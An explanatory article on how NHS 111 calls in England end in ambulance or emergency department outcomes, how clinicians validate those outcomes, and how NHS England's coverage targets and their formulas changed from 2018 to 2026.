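# Clinician validation of NHS 111 ambulance and emergency department outcomes

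## How does a call to NHS 111 end in an ambulance or a trip to A&E?

People in England call NHS 111 when they need medical help soon but do not think they are facing an emergency, for which the number is 999. The service runs day and night and is also available online. The call handler, who usually has no clinical training, reads out questions from a screen and enters the answers into software called NHS Pathways, which produces an outcome. This may be an ambulance, a visit to an emergency department (A&E), a conversation with a GP or pharmacist, or advice on managing at home. For many lower-priority ambulance and emergency department outcomes, NHS England, the national body that oversees the health service, asks local services to have a nurse, paramedic, GP or other clinician speak to the caller before the outcome takes effect. In this re-assessment, called validation, the clinician may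 confirm the outcome, lower its urgency or raise it.

NHS 111 is part of integrated urgent care, a group of services that also includes out-of-hours GP services and the clinicians who continue a call after the first assessment. According to NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, June 2026* (2026), ambulance services, private companies, not-for-profit organisations and NHS trusts all provide parts of it. These providers all use the same triage software.

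### The software and the people who use it

NHS Pathways is a set of linked algorithms. Each answer determines the next question, and the sequence normally ends in a "disposition". NHS England's *NHS Pathways clinical enquiries management process* uses this term to mean the level of care a patient needs and the time frame for it. About half of England's ambulance services use the same software to sort 999 calls, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) in *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. Registered clinicians with a background in urgent and emergency care write and maintain the questions but don't take the calls, so much of the clinical judgement is made before a call begins.

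The project aimed for this division of labour from early on. Digital Health's *On the right pathway* (2009) describes an attempt to find out whether a call handler with a single clinical tool could safely and consistently make the first assessment for both urgent and emergency calls, and so direct callers to an appropriate service on first contact. The developers also wanted to connect the assessment to a live directory of local services while the caller was still on the phone. England remains unusual in having call handlers make the first assessment. *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, by Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, points out that in most other countries a clinician assesses the patient directly.

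In official documents, a "health advisor" is a call handler who uses all of NHS Pathways, and a "service advisor" is one who uses only part of it. Neither is a clinician. Some NHS 111 clinicians also use NHS Pathways, while others assess callers without it. The RCGP describes call handlers as specially trained, and Sexton and colleagues describe them as having no clinical training. Both descriptions are correct because call handlers are trained to use the system.

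NHS England's *How it works* sets narrow limits on what a call handler can decide. The caller's account of the main or worst symptom determines which set of questions opens, and the answers determine the rest. If the caller has no single main symptom, the call handler should seek clinical advice. If the call becomes too complex to triage safely, a clinician takes over. One part of the software, Module 2, is available only to trained in-house clinicians, who use it for those complex calls and for validation. Call handlers do not diagnose the illness. They ask about symptoms to establish how soon the patient needs care and what kind.

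### One call, step by step

This example follows an invented caller, a 40-year-old woman who rings NHS 111 on a Sunday evening with stomach pain that began after lunch. Her answers and the details of the questions are also invented, but the order of events follows NHS England's published description.

The call handler begins with Module 0, which deals with situations that cannot wait, and checks whether the woman is conscious, breathing normally, choking or having a fit. This module also covers serious conditions that callers often name themselves, such as a heart attack, a stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction) or a blood sugar problem. NHS England says these declarations are taken seriously at the outset because callers who make them are often right. If an answer is serious enough, it triggers an emergency ambulance and the questions end. The woman with stomach pain has none of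 these problems, so the call moves on, although Module 0 rules out only some life-threatening conditions.

Module 1 opens with a picture of a human body that matches the patient's age and sex. The call handler selects the abdomen and then the set of questions for abdominal pain. These too run from the most dangerous possibilities to the least, so a long series of questions generally means a milder problem. Suppose the caller answers no to the first several questions, but then says she thinks the pain has become severe and constant. In this invented case the questions stop there, and the disposition is to attend an emergency treatment centre within a few hours. The outcome might have been an ambulance if she had answered differently two questions earlier, or a GP if she had answered this one differently.

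The disposition has a "Dx" code, a short label for a type of care and a time frame. Sexton and colleagues give the example of a code for contacting a primary care service within six hours. NHS England uses a mapping file to sort the codes into the groups that appear in its statistics.

The call handler then looks for somewhere to send her by searching the Directory of Services, a central national database of services involved in patient care. The directory combines the disposition with what the call has already established, such as her location, and returns a list. Services are ranked by how close they are, when they are open and what they have available, according to NHS England's *DOS (Directory of local services)*. If the urgent treatment centre in her town closes in twenty minutes, the hospital A&E may well be first on the list. She accepts it, hears some advice on what to do if she gets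 worse, and hangs up. In July 2026 the median time from the start of triage to the end of the care advice was 320 seconds across 111 and 999 calls, according to NHS England's *NHS Pathways monthly triage data July 2026* (2026).

### Why minor illness can end in emergency care

The woman in the example may have indigestion, and nothing in the call showed that she had anything worse. The questions stopped because one of her answers was not reassuring enough. Since the questions rule out dangerous causes in turn, a caller must pass every question before a mild disposition to reach it, but failing one can be enough for an urgent disposition. This is how people with minor illness come to be sent to hospital.

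As an invented example, suppose a call includes ten questions, and each raises a false alarm in 3% of callers who do not have the condition it checks for. If the false alarms are independent, about 74% of callers with none of the conditions (0.97^10) would pass all ten questions, and the other 26% would get an urgent disposition. With twenty questions, 46% would get one. Real false alarms are not independent, because a caller who is frightened or in a lot of pain may give several worrying answers. That would lower the total, but it would still be well above the error rate of any one question.

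A clinician can reduce false alarms by asking a follow-up question or weighing one worrying answer against five reassuring ones. A call handler has much less room to do this. The designers could make each question less likely to trigger a referral, but then call handlers would miss more people with a real emergency, and missing a heart attack is far worse than sending someone to A&amp;E unnecessarily. Some over-referral is therefore necessary for non-clinicians to carry out the first step safely.

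Sexton and colleagues conclude that the first triage was too risk-averse for most of the calls they studied, and that it also missed some patients who needed immediate care. They note that triage which is too risk-averse creates avoidable work for emergency and urgent care and may add to delays. However, they studied calls that NHS 111 had passed to urgent care providers for a clinician to assess, not calls that had ended in an ambulance or A&E disposition, so their findings are evidence about the general caution of the first triage more than about those emergency outcomes.

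Patients can also go to A&E because a search of the Directory of Services finds no other suitable service, rather than because of their answers to the questions. The search returns only one or two emergency departments, which the database lists as a "catch-all". NHS England counts these searches separately.

### Ambulance categories, emergency treatment centres and the clinical assessment service

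After an ambulance disposition, a crew may arrive within minutes or take hours. Ambulance services in England sort incidents into four main response categories, and NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators* (2026) gives the current standard for each.

| Category | Average response | Nine in ten responses within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (life-threatening) | 7 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 2 (emergency) | 18 minutes | 40 minutes |
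| 3 (urgent) | no standard, but an aim of 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 4 (less urgent) | none | 3 hours |

In *Record delays in A&E as NHS warned over Strep A pressures*, published in the Independent, Thomas gave strokes and epilepsy as examples of the emergency category, and late labour, non-severe burns and diabetes as examples of the urgent one. Category 5 covers incidents that a clinician can probably resolve over the telephone. Validation of NHS 111 calls applies to Categories 3 and 4.

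Ambulance response times are slower than the standards. In February 2026 the average was 7 minutes 50 seconds for Category 1 and 28 minutes 57 seconds for Category 2, according to NHS Providers (2026), the membership body for NHS trusts. The Category 2 average was well over the 18-minute standard but within the temporary 30-minute target in NHS England's recovery plan. With crews this stretched, sending an ambulance to someone who doesn't need it may keep a sicker patient waiting.

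Once NHS 111 has passed an incident on, the ambulance service must manage it in the same way as a 999 call. For example, it may not put the incident in a separate queue for further checks merely because it came from 111. The response time is measured from when the incident arrives in the ambulance service's dispatch system, so the ambulance standard does not cover any time the patient spent waiting for an NHS 111 clinician before then.

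"Emergency treatment centre" (ETC) is a broader term than A&E. An ETC disposition may lead to a major emergency department (NHS type 1), a single-specialty one such as an eye hospital (type 2), or another urgent care site. The site depends on the Directory of Services search. Statistics on ETC dispositions therefore overstate how many people NHS 111 sends to hospital emergency departments.

The clinical assessment service (CAS) is the group of clinicians to whom NHS 111 passes calls for further assessment by telephone. Many of these calls don't have an ambulance or A&E disposition, since one common disposition is to speak to a clinician, either within 20 minutes or over a longer period. The call handler may transfer the caller directly, or the clinician may ring back. The same clinicians also validate ambulance and A&E dispositions, so they have to divide their time between the two.

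### How many calls end this way

NHS 111 answered 18.6 million calls from April 2025 to March 2026, about 50,900 a day, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). These calls led to 17.6 million final dispositions, of which 2.09 million (12%) were for an ambulance and 1.24 million (7%) were for a type 1 or 2 emergency department. The largest group, 43%, was advice to contact or speak to primary care, which mostly means a GP. Another 9% were advice to self-care.

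The annual chart has no total for ETC dispositions, but the monthly statistics do. In June 2026, 11.5% of triaged calls ended in a referral to the ambulance service and 15.0% in a recommendation to attend an ETC, compared with 11.9% and 14.0% a year earlier. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection (provisional)* (2026) gives provisional shares for July 2026 of 11.5% and 15.5%. Roughly one triaged call in four therefore ends in an ambulance referral or a recommendation to attend an ETC. Comparing the monthly ETC shares with the annual 7% for type 1 and 2 departments suggests that about half of ETC dispositions are for an emergency department in the ordinary sense.

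These shares reflect changes that clinicians make after the NHS Pathways assessment, so they do not measure what NHS Pathways recommends. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection Specification 2026-27* (2026) instructs providers to count only the final disposition when a CAS has assessed the caller, so that no patient appears twice. There is a limited exception for calls that go to a CAS outside the area. If a nurse rings the woman with stomach pain and decides that she can see her GP in the morning, the provider counts only the primary care disposition, and the published ETC share does not include the call handler's original ETC disposition.

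The same final figure can result from very different software outputs. If 12 in every 100 callers end up with an ambulance, NHS Pathways may have produced 12 ambulance dispositions and clinicians changed none, or it may have produced 18 and clinicians lowered six. Lowered calls can also remain in emergency care. If four of those six went to an ETC instead, validation would have raised the ETC share while cutting the ambulance share. The 12% also covers all ambulance categories, including life-threatening calls, which are not validated.

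A clinician spoke to the caller in 45.5% of triaged calls in June 2026. That leaves a lot of room for clinicians to change the initial disposition, but the figure also includes the many callers whose first disposition was to speak to a clinician. NHS England separately counts calls that initially received a Category 3 or 4 ambulance disposition and calls that initially received an ETC disposition.

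## What happens when a clinician validates the outcome?

NHS England defines which calls are eligible for validation and how services record the result. Local services decide much of the rest, including who makes the call, how quickly they make it and what software they use.

Ambulance and ETC dispositions from telephone calls follow nearly the same steps. NHS 111 Online adds a step in which the user must accept a call-back. Ambulance control rooms run a similar check on 999 calls, under more detailed national rules on how long they may delay sending a vehicle.

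### Category 3 and 4 outcomes from 111 calls

Suppose a 70-year-old man rings 111 after a fall in his garden. His back hurts too much for him to walk, and NHS Pathways produces a Category 3 ambulance disposition. This Dx code makes his call eligible for validation. With a Category 1 or 2 code, his details would have gone straight to the ambulance service.

Under NHS England's data specification for 2026-27, an initial Category 3 or 4 disposition is eligible for validation even if a clinician reached it. But if a clinician took the call from the start, the caller has already had the clinical conversation and does not wait for another. This man spoke to a call handler, so he still needs to speak to a clinician.

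The call handler may transfer the caller to a clinician while he stays on the line, which the NHS calls a warm transfer. The *South East London 111 Integrated Urgent Care Technical Specification* requires the call handler to brief the clinician aloud and the provider to record that conversation. Without a warm transfer, the call handler's system sends the case to the clinicians electronically, and one of them calls back. Mastercall's *Service on a Page* (2022) describes a 24-hour callback service in which clinicians at three allied providers receive Category 3 and 4 ambulance and A&E outcomes. They also receive patients who need a same-day face-to-face appointment and some who need primary care, so the caller joins a mixed queue.

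Before hanging up, the call handler has to tell the caller that a clinician will ring, that no ambulance is on its way yet, and that they should call again if they get worse. A caller who thinks an ambulance is already coming may ignore a call from an unfamiliar number, or put up with new symptoms because they believe help is close.

While a caller waits for the call-back, someone has to monitor the queue. The South East London rules require that person to be able to see at a glance how long each call has waited, its priority on entry, the time left before the call-back is due and a brief note of the clinical concern. The service can use this information to move a worrying case forward, but only if somebody is watching the display and a clinician is free to act.

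*How does NHS 111 determine the right course of action*, by the 111 provider HUC, describes paramedics and nurses taking over calls in the contact centre, with GPs and pharmacists as more senior support.

#### What the validator can see

The validator starts with more information than the call handler had. The first triage is available in some form, and under the *South East London 111 Integrated Urgent Care Technical Specification*, clinicians should also be able to open the patient's records when this would help and they have permission. These include the Summary Care Record (a national extract of the GP record), the GP record itself, care plans, special notes about the patient and child protection information. A national repeat caller service checks for recent contacts at the start of each encounter and lets clinicians open the records of those contacts.

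For the man with back pain, the record might show that he takes a blood thinner or has osteoporosis, either of which would make a fall more worrying. Or it might show a long history of back pain that has settled each time with painkillers. The call handler could have asked about some of this, but the validator can check the record against what the patient says and ask about anything that doesn't fit. Over the telephone, though, the validator can't examine his back, and a frightened patient may describe the same pain differently to two people twenty minutes apart.

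#### Which software the validator uses

Validators who use NHS Pathways, whom NHS England's data specification calls "clinical advisors", can continue the existing triage using the system's validation function. Validators who do not use NHS Pathways can make their own assessment and choose from a separate set of outcomes, which the service then maps to the national reporting groups.

This choice affects how much of the first assessment the clinician can reuse. The South East London specification says that patients should not have to repeat assessments as they move through the service, and that providers should let clinicians continue an existing one where possible. It also says that the national messaging standards do not officially support continuing an NHS Pathways triage in a different system. A clinician on another system must receive information about the earlier consultation, but may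 have to start the questions again. Validating the man's disposition could therefore mean continuing from the call handler's answers or taking a fresh history.

#### The final disposition and the handover

Since April 2026 NHS England has asked providers to report in more detail where lowered calls go. The table lists the outcomes the specification recognises for both telephone routes. Same day emergency care (SDEC) is a hospital service that assesses and treats patients without admitting them overnight.

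| First disposition | Raised to | Unchanged | Lowered to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 3 or 4 ambulance | Category 1 or 2 ambulance | Category 3 or 4 ambulance | ETC, primary care, another service (including SDEC), self-care or other outcome |
| ETC | Ambulance of any category from 1 to 4 | ETC | Primary care, another service (including SDEC), self-care or other outcome |

If the man's daughter can drive him, the validator may replace the ambulance with an ETC disposition. If he goes to SDEC instead, he avoids the emergency department but still travels to a hospital.

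If the patient still needs an ambulance, the validator's system sends an electronic request to the right ambulance service. For other outcomes, the validator can search the Directory of Services, book an appointment where the receiving service allows it, or send an electronic prescription to a pharmacy. A prescription can end the episode in the same call, which a call handler could not do. The patient's GP practice should receive a message about the contact by 8am on the next working day. If a call handler passed the patient to a CAS clinician, the practice gets only the final message, which gives the clinician's outcome.

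#### Who holds clinical responsibility

Responsibility moves with the case from one organisation to the next, and providers set out in local agreements when it passes between them. These agreements matter most where one company answers the calls and another employs the clinicians. If a patient collapses while waiting for validation, both companies have had some part in their care, so the agreement needs to make clear which was responsible at that point. A clinician who changes the patient's disposition is professionally accountable for the decision, whether or not software suggested it. The ambulance service takes over responsibility once the request enters its dispatch system.

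Telephone assessment may continue after that handover. NHS England's ambulance data specification of January 2026 allows an ambulance service to validate suitable incidents from either 111 or 999. The man could speak to a 111 nurse who confirms that he needs an ambulance, and then to a control room paramedic who reconsiders that decision. In its *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2025), NHS England tells ambulance services to avoid this duplication by assessing patients only once "wherever possible".

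### Emergency treatment centre outcomes from 111 calls

In the earlier example, the woman with stomach pain received an ETC disposition, accepted the hospital A&E and hung up. With validation, the call handler would first pass her to the clinical queue. The clinician would have the same kinds of information and software as for the man with back pain, and would choose from the outcomes in the second row of the table.

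A caller with an emergency department outcome can get to hospital without anyone's help. A service can hold back an ambulance request until a clinician has made a decision, but it cannot stop a caller with a car from setting off. If she has heard that her symptoms may need emergency care and nobody calls back for an hour, she may well leave. By the time the nurse rings, she may be in a waiting room, with little left to validate. What the call handler tells her about the wait and how quickly the nurse calls back therefore matter more than they do for ambulance outcomes.

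Suppose the nurse does reach her at home. If the pain has eased and her other answers are reassuring, the nurse may book her with a GP or advise her on looking after herself. If she turns out to be in early pregnancy and feels faint, the nurse should suspect an ectopic pregnancy, which can cause dangerous internal bleeding, and may send an emergency ambulance. By asking the same few extra questions, the nurse can find out whether the call handler's disposition was too cautious, as in the first case, or not cautious enough, as in the second.

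The nurse may also agree that she needs to be seen urgently but find a better place for it. Urgent treatment centres and A&E departments both belong to the ETC group, so moving her from one to the other doesn't change the disposition, though it may still be the most useful result of the call. If she does need A&E, some departments offer a booked time slot or arrival window, so she could wait at home for part of the evening.

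### NHS 111 Online

Patients who use NHS 111 online answer the questions without a call handler. If their answers lead to an outcome that is eligible for validation, the website can offer a call-back from a clinician. Patients who decline do not enter the clinical queue, so no clinician reviews the outcome. NHS England therefore counts people who accept a call-back separately from those who then speak to a clinician. Some people will decline the call-back, and some who accept will not speak to a clinician.

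Four Dx codes mark outcomes that are waiting for validation. Dx333 stands for an ambulance disposition, and the other three stand for ETC dispositions within one hour (Dx334), four hours (Dx337) and twelve hours (Dx338). The codes show the receiving clinician what the software would have recommended, and how soon, before the clinician calls. A 40-minute wait for validation would use up two-thirds of the hour in which a Dx334 patient was supposed to reach a treatment centre, but it would hardly matter for a Dx338 patient.

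All four codes remain in use. NHS England's ambulance data specification of January 2026 lists them among the final dispositions that an ambulance service may not count as "hear and treat", the term for calls that it resolves by telephone without sending anyone. The exclusion makes sense because a patient whose record ends with one of these codes is still waiting for a clinician. Since the codes appear in ambulance rules, they are probably used outside the online service too.

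After the user accepts, the website sends the case electronically to a local clinical service. UEC Digital Services, the NHS team that supports NHS 111 Online, asks areas to give 28 working days' notice when they add, change or retire a service, so that it can test the connections. The team also provides a spreadsheet for estimating how many online cases will reach local clinicians, including the low-priority ambulance and emergency department cases that are eligible for validation. The January 2024 version bases its distribution of outcomes on activity from January to March 2023, so an area using it today would be planning from old patterns of use.

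The *South East London 111 Integrated Urgent Care Technical Specification* requires the patient's typed answers to reach the clinician, to spare both of them repetition. Nobody has heard these patients speak before the clinician calls, whereas a call handler would have heard them during triage. The call is therefore the first conversation about the illness as well as a check on the software. The clinician may be the first person to notice that someone is too breathless to finish a sentence, or that a user who ticked "severe pain" is chatting comfortably.

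### When no clinician is free, or the caller does not answer

Each 111 service sets its own call-back times and the procedure to follow when they are missed. NHS England's data specification includes counts of callers with a Category 3 or 4 disposition who speak to a clinician within 30 minutes and within an hour, but it does not set a time limit after which the ambulance must be sent even if no clinician has spoken to the caller. That limit belongs in the local procedure, along with the name or role of the person who watches the queue and decides when to send the ambulance.

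The safest general rule is to keep the first disposition until a clinician has spoken to the patient and changed it. That disposition may be over-cautious, but it comes from the only completed assessment. If no nurse becomes free to ring the man with back pain, the service should eventually send his ambulance request, and if nobody can ring the woman with stomach pain, she should go to the treatment centre. Leaving either patient in the queue indefinitely would in effect lower the disposition without an assessment.

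An unanswered call is harder to interpret, because the man may have fallen asleep or gone to hospital with a neighbour, or he may be unconscious. A clinician who can't reach him has no new reason to cancel the ambulance, and the local procedure has to specify how many times to try and what to do next. Under the reporting rules, the recorded wait for validation in 111 ends only when the clinician and the caller are speaking, whereas in a 999 control room it ends when the clinician first tries to make contact, even if nobody answers.

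The 999 rules are more explicit about what happens to the ambulance.

### The equivalent check in 999 control rooms

Someone who dials 999 speaks to a call handler in an ambulance control room, officially an emergency operations centre. The call handler here also uses triage software that assigns a category. NHS England's service specification requires calls that need a coordinated response but not an immediate ambulance to then go through "clinical navigation", validation or both.

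In navigation, a clinician called the navigator rapidly reviews eligible incidents and picks out patients who might be better served by a telephone assessment, which a validator then carries out. An NHS 111 service may send every eligible code to its clinical queue, but in a control room the navigator first selects which patients go to a validator. Navigators and validators belong to a clinical support hub that must operate at all hours. The hub also advises dispatchers about patients waiting for a vehicle, so a clinician can step in when a low-priority patient seems to be getting worse.

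#### Which calls are eligible and how long they can wait

Category 1 calls are never eligible for the 999 check. All Category 3 and 4 calls are eligible unless the Emergency Call Prioritisation Advisory Group, the national body that advises on these codes, has excluded them on safety grounds. Category 2 calls that the group has approved are also eligible, so the 999 check covers a wider range of calls than the one in 111. During escalation, ambulance services may also review Category 2 calls that are normally excluded.

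For approved Category 2 calls, NHS England limits how long a service may hold back an ambulance. In normal conditions, a navigator has up to five minutes after the software assigns the code to select the call for validation. If the navigator selects it, the service may hold the ambulance for another ten minutes. The call then automatically returns to its original place in the dispatch queue, unless a navigator reviews it at that point and keeps it in the validation queue, which is allowed where clinical capacity and local rules permit.

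When the ambulance service declares extreme pressure, the limits rise to ten minutes for navigation and thirty for validation. Together these equal the 40-minute standard for reaching nine in ten Category 2 patients. Even the ordinary fifteen minutes would use up most of the 18-minute standard for the average response. The response clock keeps running throughout, so a slow validation lengthens the ambulance service's recorded response times.

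The specification has no such time limit for Categories 3 and 4. Under it, patients may queue for a clinician even if this delays the ambulance, but they should not wait unnecessarily or suffer clinically as a result. The service has to set its own working limit based on that principle.

#### What the control room can decide

A 999 validator may close the call with advice, refer the patient to another service, or confirm an ambulance in the same, a lower or a higher category. They may refer the patient to a GP, an urgent treatment centre or an emergency department that the patient can reach independently, and the ambulance service may send a taxi. Some control rooms pass suitable patients to the same CAS clinicians who handle 111 calls. Mastercall receives patients from 111, 111 Online and 999 in one service.

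A call that the navigator does not select for validation goes to dispatch, but it can still be reassessed if there is new information or the patient's condition changes. NHS England calls this "additional clinical assessment" and says it should not delay the ambulance unnecessarily. A registered healthcare professional must carry it out. Call handlers can also repeat the triage when a patient rings back or when they ring to check on someone. Since October 2023, the outcome of an outgoing call may lower the category if the call handler uses the approved software. A lower category in a 999 record therefore does not prove that a clinician spoke to the patient. The category cannot change after the vehicle arrives.

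#### NHS Pathways and the other dispatch system

South East Coast Ambulance Service (SECAmb) uses NHS Pathways to triage its 999 calls, according to its *EOC Call Handling Procedure* (2026). In a service like this, Dx codes mean the same thing as they do in 111. The other system in the national rules is the Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System (AMPDS, or MPDS in some documents). A control room that uses AMPDS gives its own callers AMPDS codes, but patients from 111 arrive with an NHS Pathways outcome, so its clinicians have to understand both.

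The two systems also handle the end of a call differently. In NHS Pathways, a final Dx code shows whether the patient received self-care advice or a referral, while services on AMPDS use separate "stop codes" for this, such as self-care or refer to GP. AMPDS also has a group of outcomes called omega for patients who do not need an ambulance, which correspond roughly to the self-care dispositions in NHS Pathways. Some NHS Pathways calls reach a control room clinician with the triage unfinished, because the first disposition was to have a clinician complete it. The clinician then makes the first full decision about the patient and has no ambulance disposition to confirm or reject.

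NHS England's service specification requires every clinician who makes decisions in a control room to use decision-support software, whichever system the control room uses. The clinician's software can differ from the call handler's. This requirement affects the response clock.

### Category 5

Category 5 has no response standard of its own, and its codes point to outcomes such as a GP appointment, an urgent treatment centre or self-care. NHS England describes the category as a recommendation that a call handler can close the call if the service has suitable scripts and governance. Many patients still speak to a clinician first. Patients would probably not notice the difference, but the ambulance data specification calls this conversation "clinical assessment" and keeps the word "validation" for Categories 2 to 4.

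If a clinician decides that a Category 5 patient needs an ambulance, they raise the call to one of the other categories. If no clinician rings and the service sends an ambulance, the incident defaults to Category 3. The response time starts from the original call. Suppose the software assigns Category 5 at 10pm, no clinician becomes available, and an ambulance arrives at 11.50pm. NHS England would count that as a Category 3 response of 1 hour 50 minutes.

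This reporting rule applies once the service has dispatched an ambulance, and does not state how long the service may wait for a clinician before dispatching one. NHS England also asks services to count these defaults separately, including those that happen because no suitable alternative service is available. The count excludes patients whom a clinician assessed and moved to Category 3 because they needed it, so it gives an idea of how often services send an ambulance to a Category 5 patient because no clinician or suitable alternative service is available. Before October 2022, these incidents stayed in Category 5 and did not affect Category 3 response times.

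When a patient calls late in the evening with a low-priority problem, the service that would suit them may be closed until morning. National rules allow an ambulance service to leave such a patient at home overnight, but only after a clinician has completed a structured assessment and judged the wait to be safe. If the patient calls again or describes something new, the ambulance service must apply the usual rules for repeating the triage. If the patient does not answer the follow-up call in the morning, it must raise the call to a suitable category and send someone in good time.

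### When a higher category restarts the clock

Under NHS England's ambulance data specification, the official response time may restart from zero when a 999 clinician raises the category, depending on what caused the change.

| What happened | When the clock starts |
|---|---|
| A clinician reassesses the patient, and the assessment software gives a higher category | When the clinician changes the category |
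| A clinician cannot reach the patient, or the software gives no higher category, but the clinician treats the call as more urgent anyway | At the original start |
| The patient gets worse later in the original call, after the software has assigned a category | When the category changes, but only if the new one is Category 1 |
| A further call from the patient, or from a call handler, leads to a higher category | From the later call |
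| A patient held overnight does not answer the morning call, and the clinician raises the category | When the clinician changes the category |

For example, a patient's call becomes Category 3 at 8pm. A paramedic in the control room rings at 8.50pm, works through the assessment software and changes the call to Category 2 at 8.55pm, and an ambulance arrives at 9.20pm. The service reports a Category 2 response of 25 minutes, although the patient has waited 80 minutes. If the paramedic had got no answer and decided to hurry the ambulance out of concern, and it had arrived at the same time, the original clock would have kept running and the service would have recorded a response of 80 minutes.

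When a service merely moves a long-waiting patient up the queue, NHS England calls the change an "overrule" and expects the incident to stay in its original category for reporting. This stops the service from improving its figures that way. But if a patient was in the wrong category from the start and is later moved to Category 2, the figures leave out the earlier wait, so the response can look fairly prompt. The earlier wait is also missing from the ambulance figures when a 111 validator raises a call to Category 2, because it came before the ambulance clock started.

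## What do NHS England's validation targets count?

NHS England judges validation in NHS 111 by coverage, the share of eligible calls in which a clinician spoke to the caller. Since April 2026 it has asked services to reach 95% of callers with a Category 3 or 4 ambulance disposition. It also asks them to reach 80% of the combined group of these callers and those with an ETC disposition. The targets don't measure how long callers waited, what the clinicians decided, or whether those decisions were right.

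### Why NHS England asked for validation

NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Key Performance Indicators and Quality Standards 2018* listed fifteen key performance indicators (KPIs), which NHS commissioners apply to the services they pay for. Two of them covered validation, and both were meant to reduce the number of "inappropriate" ambulance and A&E outcomes.

By 2021 the purpose of validation had become to "assure the appropriateness" of dispositions, and the 2026 version keeps that wording. A nurse who speaks to ten callers and confirms ten ambulances may have checked as thoroughly as possible that they were appropriate, without reducing ambulance dispositions at all. In both years, though, NHS England measured only how many calls were checked.

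*Paramedics' perceptions and experiences of NHS 111 in the south west* is a 2020 interview study of seven frontline paramedics who attended patients referred by 111. They talked about call handlers making clinical decisions without clinical training, caution and liability, and calls arriving with the wrong priority. They also described unwarranted extra demand on the ambulance service and conflict between the professions. The study recommended more accurate triage software and fewer inappropriate referrals.

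These interviews came two years after the 2018 targets, so they can't explain why NHS England set them, but they do show how the problem looked to paramedics. With only seven people from one region, they can't show how common it was. Paramedics also meet only the patients who still have an ambulance coming at the end of the process, so they don't see callers whose ambulance a clinician has already cancelled, or callers who should have had an ambulance and didn't get one.

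### How the targets changed between 2018 and 2026

NHS England's *Integrated urgent care* (2021) introduced a time limit for ambulance calls. *Integrated urgent care* (2023) removed that limit and raised the threshold. The current set of targets, which NHS England told services to use from April 2026, raised the thresholds again and merged the ETC target into a combined one.

| Indicators | Term for the check | Category 3 and 4 ambulance calls | Emergency department or ETC calls |
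|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Revalidated | 50% | 50% |
| 2021/22 | Validated | 50% within 30 minutes | 50% |
| 2023/24 | Receive remote clinical intervention | 75% | 50% |
| From April 2026 | Receive remote clinical intervention | 95% | No separate target, but 80% of both groups combined |

NHS England also amended the indicators in 2025, so the rise from 75% to 95% may have come in more than one step. It has cut the total number of indicators from fifteen in 2018 to six now, but has kept two on validation, which gives validation a much larger place in how commissioners judge a service.

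#### The 30-minute limit

The 2021/22 target was a good deal harder to meet than the 2018 one, which had no deadline. Services had to divide the number of ambulance calls validated within 30 minutes by the number of all eligible ambulance calls, including those never validated, so a late call-back counted the same as no call-back.

Suppose a service has 100 eligible ambulance calls. Its clinicians speak to 80 of the callers, 45 of them within half an hour. Under the 2021/22 rules, the service scores 45% and misses the 50% target. Under the 2023/24 rules, the same work scores 80% and meets the 75% target. To meet the higher target, a service had to speak to a larger share of callers, but it could now count conversations that took place after the first half hour.

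Only one of the six current indicators concerns how long callers wait for a clinician. Its target is for 90% of clinician call-backs to happen within the agreed time, and it covers callers whose initial disposition was to speak to a clinician. It does not cover the man with back pain, whose disposition was a Category 3 ambulance. NHS England still collects his waiting time but has no national target for it.

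#### When "validation" became "remote clinical intervention"

The new name arrived in April 2023, but the meaning had already widened a year earlier. NHS England publishes a data specification alongside the indicators to tell providers exactly what to count, and the wording changed in stages:

- NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection Specification v1.4* (2019) asked how many calls services "revalidated", without a definition of the word.
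- NHS England's *IUC ADC Specification 2021 22 v1.0* (2021) changed this to "validated", again without a definition.
- NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection Specification 2022-23* (2022) kept "validated" and defined it. A call counted if a clinician had spoken to the caller at any point, including calls that a clinician answered from the start.
- NHS England's *IUC ADC Specification 2023 24 v1.0* (2023) replaced "validated" with "receive remote clinical intervention" and left that definition as it was.

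The 2023 name is more accurate. If a nurse answers the phone herself and decides that the caller needs an ambulance, she has no earlier decision to validate, but the 2022 rules treated her own decision as a validation.

Coverage figures from before 2022 are harder to interpret because there was no national definition. One provider could have counted only second assessments while another counted any contact with a clinician. NHS England warns that it has changed the specification many times since April 2021 and that not all items are comparable with earlier ones.

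Waiting times for ETC calls have a similar problem. Until April 2023, the recorded wait for these calls ended when the clinician completed the validation, while the wait for ambulance calls ended when the clinician began it. Under the 2023 specification, both waits ended when the clinician spoke to the caller. If an ETC caller waited 20 minutes for a nurse and they then talked for 10 minutes, the recorded wait would have been 30 minutes in March 2023 and 20 minutes in April.

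### The two current formulas

Both targets use four counts from the data specification.

| Code | What providers count |
|---|---|
| E19 | Calls with an initial Category 3 or 4 ambulance disposition |
| E20 | Calls in E19 in which a clinician spoke to the caller |
| E26 | Calls with an initial ETC disposition |
| E27 | Calls in E26 in which a clinician spoke to the caller |

The ambulance target, KPI 5, is:

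E20 / E19 ≥ 95%

The combined target, KPI 6, is:

(E27 + E20) / (E26 + E19) ≥ 80%

Both targets count ambulance calls. NHS England says the combined target is meant to ensure that ETC dispositions are appropriate, but a high score on ambulance calls can make up for a lower one on ETC calls.

A hypothetical service has 250 eligible ambulance calls and 750 ETC calls. Its clinicians speak to 238 of the ambulance callers (just over 95%) and 562 of the ETC callers (just under 75%). That is 800 of 1,000 callers, or 80%, so the service meets both targets even though about a quarter of its ETC callers did not speak to a clinician.

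How far ETC coverage can fall depends on the mix of calls. If a service just meets the ambulance target, and ambulance calls make up a share *a* of all its eligible calls, the ETC coverage it needs is:

(0.80 − 0.95*a*) / (1 − *a*)

The service needs to reach about 78% of ETC callers if ambulance calls are a tenth of the total, but only 65% if they are half. Both figures are higher than the 50% that NHS England asked for in 2023/24, but the percentage required differs in each area.

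The mix also makes it risky to rank areas by their combined score. If two areas both reach 95% of ambulance callers and 75% of ETC callers, one where half the eligible calls are for ambulances scores 85% and passes, while one where a tenth are for ambulances scores 77% and fails. A commissioner who wants to compare the two should calculate E27/E26 separately, as the 2023/24 indicator did.

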